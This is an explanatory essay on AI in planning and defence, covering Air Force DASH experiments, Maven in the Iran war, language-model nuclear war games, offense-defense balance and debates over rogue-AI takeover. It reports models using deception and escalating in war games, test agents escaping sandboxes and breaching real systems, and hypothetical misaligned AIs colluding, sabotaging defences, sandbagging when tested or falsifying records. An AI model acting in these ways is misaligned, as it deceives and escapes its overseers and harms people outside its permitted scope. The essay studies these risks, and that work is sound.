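People might still have a role on a planning team after AI becomes better at planning, because someone has to set the team's aims, such as whether a city should protect its hospitals or its water supply first. An AI could predict what residents would choose, but the choice would still be theirs. These experiments cannot measure the value of this role because the researchers set the aim before they score anyone. In the warehouse game, even the people who gave strategic guidance were only advising on how to make a profit.

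People can also supply private information. Suppose the official in the earlier example has confidential reports that settle 40 of the 1,000 questions, and the AI gets only half of those 40 right without them. Using the reports raises the team's score from 90% to 92%, and better reasoning alone might not let the AI close that gap. Someone could give the AI the reports, but defenders who suspect it is misaligned have good reason not to. Researchers have only partly studied this role. *ComplLLM* (2026) cites several methods for using what people know and a model does not, but in many experiments, including the one by Zöller and colleagues, the people and the AI see the same information.

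Authority is different, because a person can hold it without improving any decision. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, Emanuel and colleagues think AI alone will probably soon outperform doctors, and teams led by doctors, at five basic mental tasks in medicine. Their August 2026 article in *JAMA* also notes that regulation and liability still assume a supervising human. In nearly all the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person had the final say, and on average the team did worse than the better partner alone. The most important benefit of this arrangement against a rogue AI is that someone can refuse to carry out its plan, but researchers have not measured that benefit.

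The remaining role for people is to notice when the AI is solving the wrong problem. The lost orders are a small, measured example, because the model was planning around stock that would never arrive. But there is evidence that people miss such problems. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which advice from a consistently biased AI made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing the clinicians visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not fully prevent this.

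## What have armed forces gained from AI planning tools?

Military staffs, unlike the doctors and warehouse managers in those experiments, plan against an enemy. They often have to plan quickly, and several armed forces now use AI to help. The US Air Force has compared the speed of AI tools with that of its own personnel. The war with Iran that began in February 2026 is a much less controlled test of such tools.

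### How a staff makes a plan

Planning usually begins with an order from a higher headquarters, such as an order to keep a port open for a month. In mission analysis, the staff works out what the order requires, what forces and time are available, and what the enemy might do. It then drafts several candidate plans, called courses of action, each with its own forces, timing and risks. Officers test each plan by playing out the enemy's likely responses, sometimes just by talking through them over a map. The commander chooses a plan or asks for changes, and the staff turns the choice into detailed orders.

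The Air Force's experiments concern battle management, a faster, smaller version of this process in which a crew directs aircraft and other forces during a fight. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, describes AI tools that recommend what the crew could do about a target, rank the weapons or other means of doing it, and add the support the plan needs, such as refuelling aircraft.

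SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* reports that the Air Force has mapped more than 50 decisions to see where automation fits. A human "in the loop" helps construct a decision, while a human "on the loop" makes the final decision after the computer has sorted, ranked and recommended the options. People keep their authority in either case, but those on the loop mostly see what the computer has selected.

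### Where armed forces use AI

The best-known tool is Maven, a decision-support system made by Palantir. It combines data from many sources and proposes options, but leaves the decision to a person. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. RTÉ reports that Maven had already provided information for American airstrikes in Iraq and Syria in 2024.

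NATO's military command bought its own version of Maven in 2025. Ukraine has built Delta, a system that puts reports from drones, satellites and troops on a shared map. China's government predicted "intelligent warfare" in its 2019 defence white paper, but its armed forces disclose little about the tools they use.

An organisation can have such a system even if most of its staff don't plan with AI. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports a Pentagon official's 2025 estimate that fewer than 50,000 of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel used any AI in their work. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees about 50 programmes for the Air Force's future battle network, says incompatible data formats are one of the toughest problems.

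### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the Air Force began DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of experiments in Las Vegas. Software companies and a military team built tools for one planning job at a time, and military crews tried them. The first experiment tested tools that suggest possible actions. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the Air Force claimed that AI made this work seven times faster without adding mistakes.

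The next two experiments produced the best-known figures. Most of them come from official accounts: the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* for DASH 2 and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* for DASH 3.

| | DASH 2, summer 2025 | DASH 3, autumn 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job | Match weapons to targets | Write a full course of action |
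| Time taken by people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time taken by AI | Under 10 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Quality | AI about as accurate as people | 97% of the best tool's plans viable, against 48% of people's |

In DASH 2, the tools also produced 30 times as many options as people working without them. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Nobody could read even one company's solutions in an hour, because that would leave less than 0.6 seconds for each.

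Estimates of the gain in speed vary widely. Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the experiments, said that AI wrote ten plans in about eight seconds while people wrote three in 16 minutes. Breaking Defense calculated that this is 400 times as many plans per minute. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, spoke of recommendations coming 16 times faster, according to ExecutiveGov. The two officers may have measured different things, but the gap is a reason not to rely on any single figure.

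General Claude also said that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. For example, the AI recommended infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, when their sensors may not find the target. A planner who didn't check the forecast could miss this error. According to the official account, one tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and a single adjustment would have raised this to over 90%. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools, so the errors don't reliably indicate how a finished product would perform.

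### How much does the 97% figure mean?

The problems in DASH 3 were harder. Besides planning an airstrike, the crews had to move aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and protect a Navy ship that was adrift. The Air Force itself judged whether the plans were viable, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The 97% figure is for the best tool. The official account gives no figure for the others, so a typical tool could have been much worse.

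Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the comparison had many caveats. The organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training, and one participant was an airman with two years' experience who had not worked with electronic warfare. The crews had an hour to solve several problems. They often forgot or misremembered details from their 20 or so pages of background, which included spreadsheets of missile and jammer statistics. The AI tools had the same material, but the company behind the best one had first cleaned all the data and rewritten the documents in a form its software could use. Experienced staff using familiar systems would probably do better than 48%.

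Because of limits in the simulation, organisers also had to introduce weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. We can therefore learn little from DASH 3 about whether the tools had stopped making the kind of mistake that General Claude described.

Writing a course of action is also only one of 13 steps the Air Force lists for producing a plan its forces can carry out. Suppose a crew takes an hour to respond to a threat and spends 19 minutes writing the course of action. Reducing the writing to one minute would cut the total to 42 minutes, or by 30%. The reduction would be larger if AI sped up the other steps too.

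In May 2026, an Air Force experiment called MASH linked tools for all three planning jobs. One captain said the crew had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one assignment a week earlier and could now complete five or six in that time. The crew's week of practice may account for some of the improvement. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes Ohlund as saying the analysis was unfinished but early trends matched the previous experiments.

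None of these accounts reports a comparison between a human-AI team and the same AI working alone. DASH 2 compared people with AI against people without it, and DASH 3's headline figures compare AI plans with human ones. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later DASH that compared crews' ordinary performance with their performance using the companies' tools. The experiments are good evidence that AI helps planners, but they do not measure complementarity. One DASH 3 participant called some of the AI's plans "80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests that people could improve them, but the official account gives no score for the improved plans.

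People should be able to help even when the AI is very good, because an officer who rejects a good plan may still have dozens of others to choose from. In chess, by contrast, a player who overrules an engine loses each good move they reject. Suppose an AI writes 100 plans, of which 97 are valid, and an officer rejects 80% of the bad plans and 5% of the good ones. The officer loses about five good plans and removes two or three bad ones. A commander who then picks a remaining plan at random has a 0.6% chance of choosing a bad one, down from 3%.

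This method fails if all the plans have the same flaw. An AI with the wrong weather forecast could recommend infrared weapons in 100 plans, and an officer who did not think of clouds would approve them all. Cropsey, who has to buy AI tools, advises limiting what AI does at first, because people can then still tell roughly what the results should look like. The same reasoning supports using narrow AI.

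### Will people keep the strategic decisions?

Drexler predicted in 2019 that competition would push armed forces to give machines control of fast tactical actions such as guiding missiles, but not of strategy. Strategic choices usually allow more time, and their quality matters more than their speed. An AI that could make an excellent strategic decision could also give people a list of excellent options, so they could benefit from its skill without giving up control.

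Drexler adds that leaders can deliberate slowly in advance and still respond fast. American officials have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, but it includes responses that would take minutes. In an emergency, a leader could also choose quickly and instinctively from a list of good options. Drexler expects that leaders will rarely face surprises that require a completely new strategy at superhuman speed, especially if they have already had excellent AI advice. Unless leaders are highly confident that AI shares their preferences, handing it increasingly high-level decisions would bring more risk for less benefit.

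Ohlund points out that an air battle manager has no authority to order a cyber or space operation, but can prepare the options for a general who does. He wants computers to prepare those options and present them as a "menu of decisions" to the right commander. The Air Force has organised its experiments in roughly this way.

The weak point in human-AI planning is that the AI chooses which options the commander sees. If it generates 300 options and the commander looks at only the top five, the AI has in effect rejected more than 98% of them before the commander makes the final choice. Drexler proposes having AI set out the costs, benefits and risks of different options without steering people towards any of them. People would still need a way to check that the AI wasn't steering them, since a misaligned adviser could leave out the best plan without saying anything false.

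Leaders may also have a strategic reason to give up control. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat can be more credible if the person making it has limited their freedom to back down. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less control over them. Drexler compares the quality and speed of decisions, so his argument leaves out this incentive.

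It is also hard to say where tactics end and strategy begins. Choosing one target is a tactical decision, but choosing a thousand in a day can determine the course of a war. If people approve each target separately on an AI's advice, they may adopt a strategy that nobody has considered as a whole.

### Does faster planning leave more time to think?

Faster planning can give people more time to check a plan. Suppose a commander must act within 20 minutes. A staff that takes 16 minutes to write three plans leaves four minutes to review them, or 80 seconds each. An AI that writes ten plans in eight seconds leaves almost two minutes for each.

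That benefit disappears if the AI writes 300 plans, because the commander would then have about four seconds for each. It also disappears if the commander uses the saved time to act sooner, which is the main attraction of these tools. In its accounts, the Air Force repeatedly mentions deciding faster than an adversary. If both sides decide faster, each has less time to review its plans and neither gains an advantage.

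Short reviews make automation bias more dangerous. This is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation too easily, even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, clinicians made worse diagnoses when a biased AI advised them. Drexler's quick, instinctive choice from a menu is safe only if every option is good, because a person in a hurry is unlikely to notice a bad one.

People can also trust AI tools too little. The War Zone describes an earlier test of AI assistants in fighter jets in which a pilot, convinced that the assistant was dangerous, switched it off before it could help. Using the tools can reduce this distrust, as it did for several DASH 3 participants who were sceptical at first. Whether their increased trust was an improvement depends on how often the tools were right, which the Air Force has not reported for most of them.

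### War games with language models

Payne, of King's College London, tested what language models do when they make the strategic decisions themselves. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and action could differ, so a model could promise restraint while preparing an attack. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

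The models showed some skill in reasoning about what their opponents believed and in using deception, which they did without instruction. But they readily crossed the nuclear threshold, although they rarely launched all-out nuclear attacks. No model chose to give in or withdraw, even when it was losing badly. At most, they reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

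Deadlines greatly changed the results. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games but only a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games but won 75% of those with a deadline, where it would launch a strategic nuclear attack to avoid defeat. Officials who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have expected it to give cautious advice. Each model played only 12 games against its rivals, so the percentages are imprecise.

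No people took part in these games, so they do not show how a human-AI team would behave. Payne thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers compare them with known patterns of human reasoning. He describes a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Newer models may behave differently, and so may the same models in other settings. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran every game in English and investigates whether another language could make models more restrained.

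For a planning team, the most worrying result is that no model gave in. A leader may badly need the option to back down, and if a model leaves it out, people can add it only if they notice.

### The Iran campaign

O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that, with Maven's help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 within a month. The first day's rate was about one target every 86 seconds.

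Analysts could still have checked every target at that pace. If each check took half an hour, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which 63 people could do in one eight-hour shift. Planners can also prepare targets long before a war starts. But a single commander who had to approve every strike would have had less than a minute and a half for each, even without sleeping.

The campaign did not bring a decisive victory. By late November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the targeting systems generate as many valuable targets as possible but do not address whether more strikes lead to strategic success. He thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory. Nobody can know how the war would have gone without AI, so the war is weak evidence about AI's overall effect. But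 it fits the DASH results, where the measured gains are in producing plans rather than in choosing a war's aims.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026).

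The site of the Minab school strike had once been a military compound. In *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, Chennamkulath (2026) says the basic problem was an intelligence record that nobody had adequately updated. An early leaked finding, which Rudaw attributes to The New York Times, also blamed outdated targeting data within Maven.

The dispute is about how much the AI contributed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, and that an unreleased Pentagon review listed old satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI among the causes. The cuts had affected an office that worked to protect civilians, and the military was using AI for work that had once taken human analysts hours. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). The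 retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision.

In March the Pentagon opened an inquiry into a strike on a school in Iran, but it delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so AI's role in the strike remains unsettled.

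Palantir's statement and the reported findings could both be true. Software that works as designed will still recommend a school as a target if its records list the school as a military compound. Former officials similarly told O'Connor that, throughout the campaign, the AI systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

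A human in the loop would not necessarily have prevented the strike either. An officer who checked the recommendation against the same old record would have agreed with it. To catch the error, the officer would have needed different evidence, such as a recent photograph, and enough time to look at it.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, responded by tightening its procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence. Comparing every target with the latest images could be a good use of narrow AI, but it will help only if the new system has newer or better evidence than the old one.

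### Planning against a machine

Military planning tools give their users an advantage over an enemy who plans more slowly. A rogue AI would not plan slowly, so the same tools would mostly help defenders fall less far behind, which could still make a takeover harder. If an attacker changed its methods every five minutes, defenders who needed 19 minutes to write a plan would finish too late to use it, while defenders who needed one minute would have four left to approve the plan and act.

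Four minutes gives several organisations little time to agree on a response. Drexler's point about nuclear strategy suggests that officials could solve this by approving responses in advance. For example, they could authorise a grid operator to disconnect a control centre as soon as it showed certain signs of intrusion. AI could help draft and test hundreds of such rules in peacetime, when people have time to check them. Participants in RAND's exercise wanted a detailed plan of this kind before a crisis began. But an attacker who learned the rules could trigger them on purpose, for example to trick the operator into cutting off a hospital.

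The published DASH figures measure how many plans a tool writes, how quickly it writes them, and whether they are viable. They do not show how well the plans would work against a capable opponent, who could anticipate a viable plan and defeat it. Maven's record in Iran comes mainly from choosing targets to attack, and AI may help more with that than with defence.

Bad data would be a greater problem against a rogue AI than it was in Iran. The record for the Minab site was wrong because nobody had adequately updated it after the site changed. A rogue AI inside the defenders' networks could deliberately alter records, and every planning tool that used them would quickly produce plausible but wrong plans. Defenders would need information the attacker could not reach, such as paper maps or reports from an engineer sent to inspect a substation. Collecting it would take far longer than the eight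 seconds an AI needs to write ten plans.

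## Does AI-assisted planning favour attackers or defenders?

If AI planning tools help attackers more than defenders, defenders could lose to a rogue AI even if their own AI were as capable as it. The best current evidence comes from software security, where people already use AI to break into systems and to protect them.

### The offense-defense balance

Scholars of war call the relative ease of attack and defence the offense-defense balance. In the founding article on it, published in 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis considered how much spending on attack achieves compared with spending on defence, and how much a side gains by moving first.

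Later scholars have mostly studied how much each side spends. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* compares the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3 to 1.

Jervis also argued that when attack is easy, states feel more threatened and are more willing to strike first. A rogue AI that expected its developers to retrain it could have the same incentive to act early.

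Other writers use the term for the amount of damage attackers do, or for how vulnerable each side is. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several such meanings and concludes that deciding which side is ahead is less useful than finding ways to help defenders. If we measure damage, AI could favour attackers by causing a wave of expensive break-ins at small companies, without making a takeover any easier.

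### What happens when both sides invest more

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the balance often changes when both sides double their spending, whereas a fixed ratio implies that it would stay the same. In the paper's models of invasions and cyberattacks, growth on both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

Their model of an invasion shows why. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, each with room for at most 100 soldiers from each side, and each defending soldier can stop two attacking soldiers. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. With 100 soldiers on each side, the defender has ten at each point. The attacker sends all 100 to one point, and 80 get through. With 200 on each side, the attacker can fill two points, and 120 get through. But with 500 on each side,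 the defender has 50 at every point, enough to stop the 100 attackers who can fit there, so none get through.

The same pattern appears in their model of software flaws. An attacker wants flaws that the defender has not found, because the defender repairs the others. If a program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, and each side finds flaws at random, the attacker can expect to have this many usable ones:

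*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

The table applies the formula to a program with 100 flaws.

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws if the attacker finds as many | Flaws the attacker must find to expect one usable flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | Impossible |

The attacker gains usable flaws if both sides improve from finding 10 flaws to finding 50, but loses most of them if both improve from 50 to 90. The last column comes closer to measuring how hard a takeover is, because it shows how good an attacker must be to succeed at all. It rises with every improvement in defence, but most of the rise comes at the end. Going from 10 flaws to 50 makes the attacker's job less than twice as hard, while going from 90 to 99 makes it ten times as hard.

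Real software differs from the model in ways that could help either side. If the attacker's and defender's AI tools tend to find the same flaws, the defender benefits, because it will have repaired more of what the attacker finds. But programmers keep adding flaws, so defenders can approach the bottom of the table only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore thought that the short-term effect of automated tools was unclear, but that very effective tools would decisively favour defence.

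### From software flaws to plans

A planner who tries to prepare for every attack has a similar problem. In the earlier example, an AI with plans for 800 of a thousand equally likely crises was ready 80% of the time. That figure holds for storms and accidents, but a rogue AI that had read the plans could choose one of the 200 crises they didn't cover. Against such an attacker, the first 800 plans are worth much less than the last 200, which close the remaining gaps.

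A program has a limited number of flaws, but nobody can list every way to attack a society. Defenders may therefore never reach the point where more planning on both sides starts to favour them. Drexler's prepared world depends on reaching that point, at least for attacks that use physical force. An easier option is to keep some plans secret, or to prepare responses, such as running a water system by hand, that work against many attacks.

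The attacker's other natural advantages are that it chooses the time and place, and that a single success may be enough. One success may be enough to break into a network, but a takeover requires many in a row. Barak (2025) makes a related point in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. If people rely on an AI to refuse dangerous requests, an attacker has to get past the refusal only once, whereas monitoring forces it to escape notice every time. With a 3% chance of detection at each action, an attacker has less than a 5% chance of completing 100 actions unnoticed. But detection helps only if somebody can still respond, and a rogue AI might act openly once it was strong enough.

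An attacker's odds depend heavily on speed. Suppose a network has ten layers of security and an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each before somebody stops it. About one attempt in a thousand succeeds. If AI speeds up the attacker enough to raise its chance at each layer to 75%, about one attempt in 18 succeeds. The defender would then need about 24 layers in total to restore the original odds.

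*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) reaches a similar result with a more detailed model. A small change in relative speed has the same effect as an enormous change in the number of attacks, but defenders can offset the change in speed with a proportionate increase in the number of defences. They can also slow the attacker down by requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting how fast data can leave a network or locking suspicious accounts. Attackers often move slowly anyway, to avoid setting off alarms. Although a slow committee delays the response to an attack, it can also hold up an attack that needs its approval.

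Defenders can also prepare in the open, with far more people and money, and share what they learn. If a rogue AI tries the same trick on 300 water utilities and each has only a 1% chance of noticing, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. That utility can then warn the others. Defenders lose this advantage if the attack reaches all 300 in the same minute, or if utilities hide break-ins to protect their reputations.

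### Barak's argument from relative power

Barak argues that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence, largely because defenders would have more resources. His example is North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. He thinks a country with its weapons and technology might have ruled the world 200 years ago. Today it is a pariah that ranks 178th in income per person, because other countries are much stronger. He concludes that the harm an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to others, so no absolute level of intelligence makes disaster certain.

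Barak then treats computing power as a rough measure of intelligence and divides it between attackers, defenders and people pursuing neutral aims such as profit. Societies now keep order by spending much more on police, armies and other protection than criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on attacks. Barak expects that order to continue if defenders also have much more AI than attackers.

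He concedes that the safe ratio might change, because AI may not help both sides equally. Suppose defenders use ten times as much computing power as attackers. If AI makes each unit of effort 100 times as effective for both sides, defenders keep their tenfold advantage. If it makes attackers' effort 100 times as effective but defenders' only 20 times, the advantage falls to twofold.

Barak gives two reasons to think the ratio will not become hopeless. First, the difficulty of an attack may grow faster than its size, since killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones. Second, he thinks greater intelligence would have helped the defenders more than the attackers in several famous surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor and 9/11. The attackers might not have tried if they had calculated better, because the attacks mostly failed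 to advance their aims. A rogue AI that planned well would not make that mistake, though it might decide to wait.

The North Korean example is only partly reassuring. North Korea does not rule the world, but stronger countries have not been able to disarm it. A rogue AI that could threaten comparable damage might survive for years while it gathered strength. The example also assumes that everyone knows which side North Korea is on. Computing power that a company assigns to defence helps defenders only if the AI running on it is aligned, and Barak says the outcome depends on having ways to ensure this.

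### A weapon that defenders cannot stop in time

Critics reply that superintelligent AI would compress perhaps a century of technical progress into a few years. Some of the new technologies would be very lethal, and defenders would need a defence against every one. If there were ten such technologies and defenders had a 90% chance of being ready for each, they would have only a 35% chance of being ready for all ten. To have a 90% chance overall, they would need about a 99% chance for each.

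The calculation treats the ten as independent, which is too pessimistic if one preparation works against several weapons. Clean indoor air, for example, protects people from many diseases. But a shared weakness, such as governments that react too slowly, could make defenders fail against several weapons at once.

Barak responds that attackers' advantage is not infinite, so enough defenders should be able to overcome it. He also expects aligned AI, if it is dominant, to discover dangerous technologies first and leave time to prepare. He notes that governments mobilised quickly and imposed harsh restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. This shows that governments can act, but even with the stronger AI they may have no effective defence. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests, for example, that even an AI that is very good at predicting how proteins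 behave might not easily find a cure for a poison that a weaker AI had helped design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology, and warns that work on AI for defence may also speed up attacks.

Nobody has a good record of predicting which new weapons will favour defence. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe note that before the First World War most analysts failed to see how strongly machine guns and barbed wire would help defenders. Armies learn to use a new weapon partly by trial and error, so its effects are hard to foresee. Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory is more useful when AI increases the supply of something that already exists, such as drones or tools for finding software flaws.

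The critics make a stronger case that AI could cause mass death than that it could take over. A weapon that kills most people would not by itself give an AI control of power stations and factories, though it could kill the people who would resist. Barak acknowledges that, even if his argument is right, AI could do enormous harm without taking over.

### The dispute over *AI 2027*

The most detailed debate over whether defences would keep up is about *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, American and Chinese companies race to build superintelligent AI, their misaligned systems combine, and in 2030 the resulting AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases.

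In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet the scenario also expects medicine to have cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can surely fit buildings with air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors that detect new viruses.

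He estimates that better air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four, rapid warnings to infected people by three, and stronger immune systems by 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18. Without protection, a person with measles infects about 15 others. An 18-fold cut would bring that below one, so each outbreak would shrink. The estimate is rough and assumes nearly everyone has the protection, and an engineered disease could spread more easily than measles.

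Buterin thinks a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already held a powerful position from attempting a takeover. Deterrence is a much easier goal for defenders than a clear victory, which he doesn't claim they would achieve. But it works only if the AI has something to lose. An AI that expected its developers to shut it down next week might accept poor odds.

Buterin also accepts that his defences would fail if the leading AI already controlled local security forces everywhere, could disable every country's defences by hacking, or dominated public information so completely that nobody tried to resist. To prevent the last of these, he wants people to have a personal AI that is loyal to them and only slightly weaker than the one trying to persuade them. Equipping politicians, civil servants and key programmers with one might be enough.

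In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) argued that technology does advance in the AI 2027 scenario. In his view, the leading companies absorb or crush their rivals, so misaligned AI systems develop nearly all the new technology, including the defences. Another participant in the discussion, abramdemski, added that if a defence would block a takeover, those systems could produce a poor version of it or none at all.

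Kokotajlo agreed that a rival company with aligned AI could block any particular line of attack, but he thought a six-month lead would probably be too large to overcome. He would have been more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader and at least one of them had aligned AI. He doubted this would happen, because he expected aligning an AI to set a company back by more than three months.

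Tom Davidson thought six months mattered less, because factories and other physical infrastructure take years to build. Each estimate may be right for a different kind of attack, since six months is little time to build a robot army but a long time to search the world's software for flaws.

Davidson also proposed a way to catch sabotage. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the AI repeatedly missed excellent ideas, that would be some evidence of misalignment. Kokotajlo replied that people would disagree about which ideas were excellent, so a clever AI could fund many impressive projects and neglect the ones that mattered. His objection is strongest for broad strategy. For software, a company can plant known flaws and count how many the AI reports, although an AI that recognised the test could behave well only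 during the test.

Several independent AI systems would not be enough to prevent a takeover if all were misaligned. Lukas Finnveden expected them to cooperate against people and divide the gains. Davidson asked why one of them would not make a deal with people instead and expose the others. Finnveden answered that people were unlikely to offer a large enough reward, and that once the AIs were capable enough, people could not tell which one was telling the truth. Human-AI planning teams would need to judge such an accusation, and their human members would probably need evidence they could check without any AI's help, such as a record of copied files.

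Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of stopping the development of superintelligence, raised a more practical objection by asking why, if defensive AI naturally stays ahead, nobody had already built one that could talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI. He added that even after COVID-19, governments had not invested massively in fast defences. Yudkowsky and Barak draw opposite lessons from the pandemic. Governments did act forcefully once people were dying, which supports Barak, but Buterin's defences have to be in place before an attack.

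Despite their disagreement, Buterin and Kokotajlo both think longer timelines would give defenders more room to prepare, and both worry about the assumption that the only way forward is to build one dominant AI and make sure it is aligned. Whether Buterin's objection succeeds depends on whether defenders have trustworthy AI not far behind the leader's, and *AI 2027* describes a world in which they don't.

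### What AI has done for attackers

Cybersecurity is the best current test because both sides can already use strong AI and the results are visible within days. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, October 2026) describes how AI agents run by the security startup Cathedral entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that did not expose its models' weights, source code or customers' conversations, and said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

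Anthropic makes some of the world's strongest AI, but access to a good model did not keep the agents out. They got in through a supplier's product, which supports the idea that attackers look for the least protected point. Anthropic's defences did partly work. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), an automated news summary, says that Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off the access the same day.

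AI agents have also broken into companies without anyone intending it. After an OpenAI test agent escaped its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. McKerchar reports in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that Anthropic found three incidents in which its model Claude had compromised outside organisations' real systems. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes these incidents to test environments that staff had set up wrongly.

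Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. Companies now test AI at a scale where even failures this rare happen. The earliest incident was in April 2026, and Anthropic discovered the incidents by reading its own records. According to the newsletter The Deep View, the three organisations had weak passwords and exposed systems, and did not detect the intrusions.

McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, concludes that the basic precautions of the past thirty years still determine whether attackers get in. This is partly good news for defenders, because they do not need advanced AI to replace a weak password. It also means we can learn little from the incidents about how a well-defended organisation would fare. But many organisations still neglect these precautions, and cheap AI agents make this neglect more dangerous because they can try far more targets than human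 attackers could.

### What AI has done for defenders

The same ability to find flaws helps defenders, who have some advantages in using it. A company can give an AI its source code, let it test every system openly and repair what it finds. An outside attacker usually has less information and has to avoid detection. Cathedral's break-in was useful to Anthropic, which learned of a weakness from researchers before a criminal used it.

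In 2016, automated systems found, exploited and patched software flaws without human help in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest held by the American defence research agency DARPA. Garfinkel and Dafoe cited the security expert Bruce Schneier's view that such tools could eventually find every flaw in a given program, but they worried that attackers might benefit most before then.

Buterin expects the same outcome. If strong tools for finding flaws are available to everyone, a developer can run them on each new program before releasing it. He expects minor software to keep its flaws, because companies will use AI to write more code instead of safer code. But he thinks people could make the most important systems secure. He admits this view is more optimistic than most expert opinion.

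The two sides' gains are hard to compare because prevented break-ins, unlike successful ones, usually don't make the news. The incidents of 2026 show that AI can help attackers against real organisations, but not how many attacks AI prevented in the same months, so they cannot settle which side has gained more.

### Finding a flaw is faster than fixing it everywhere

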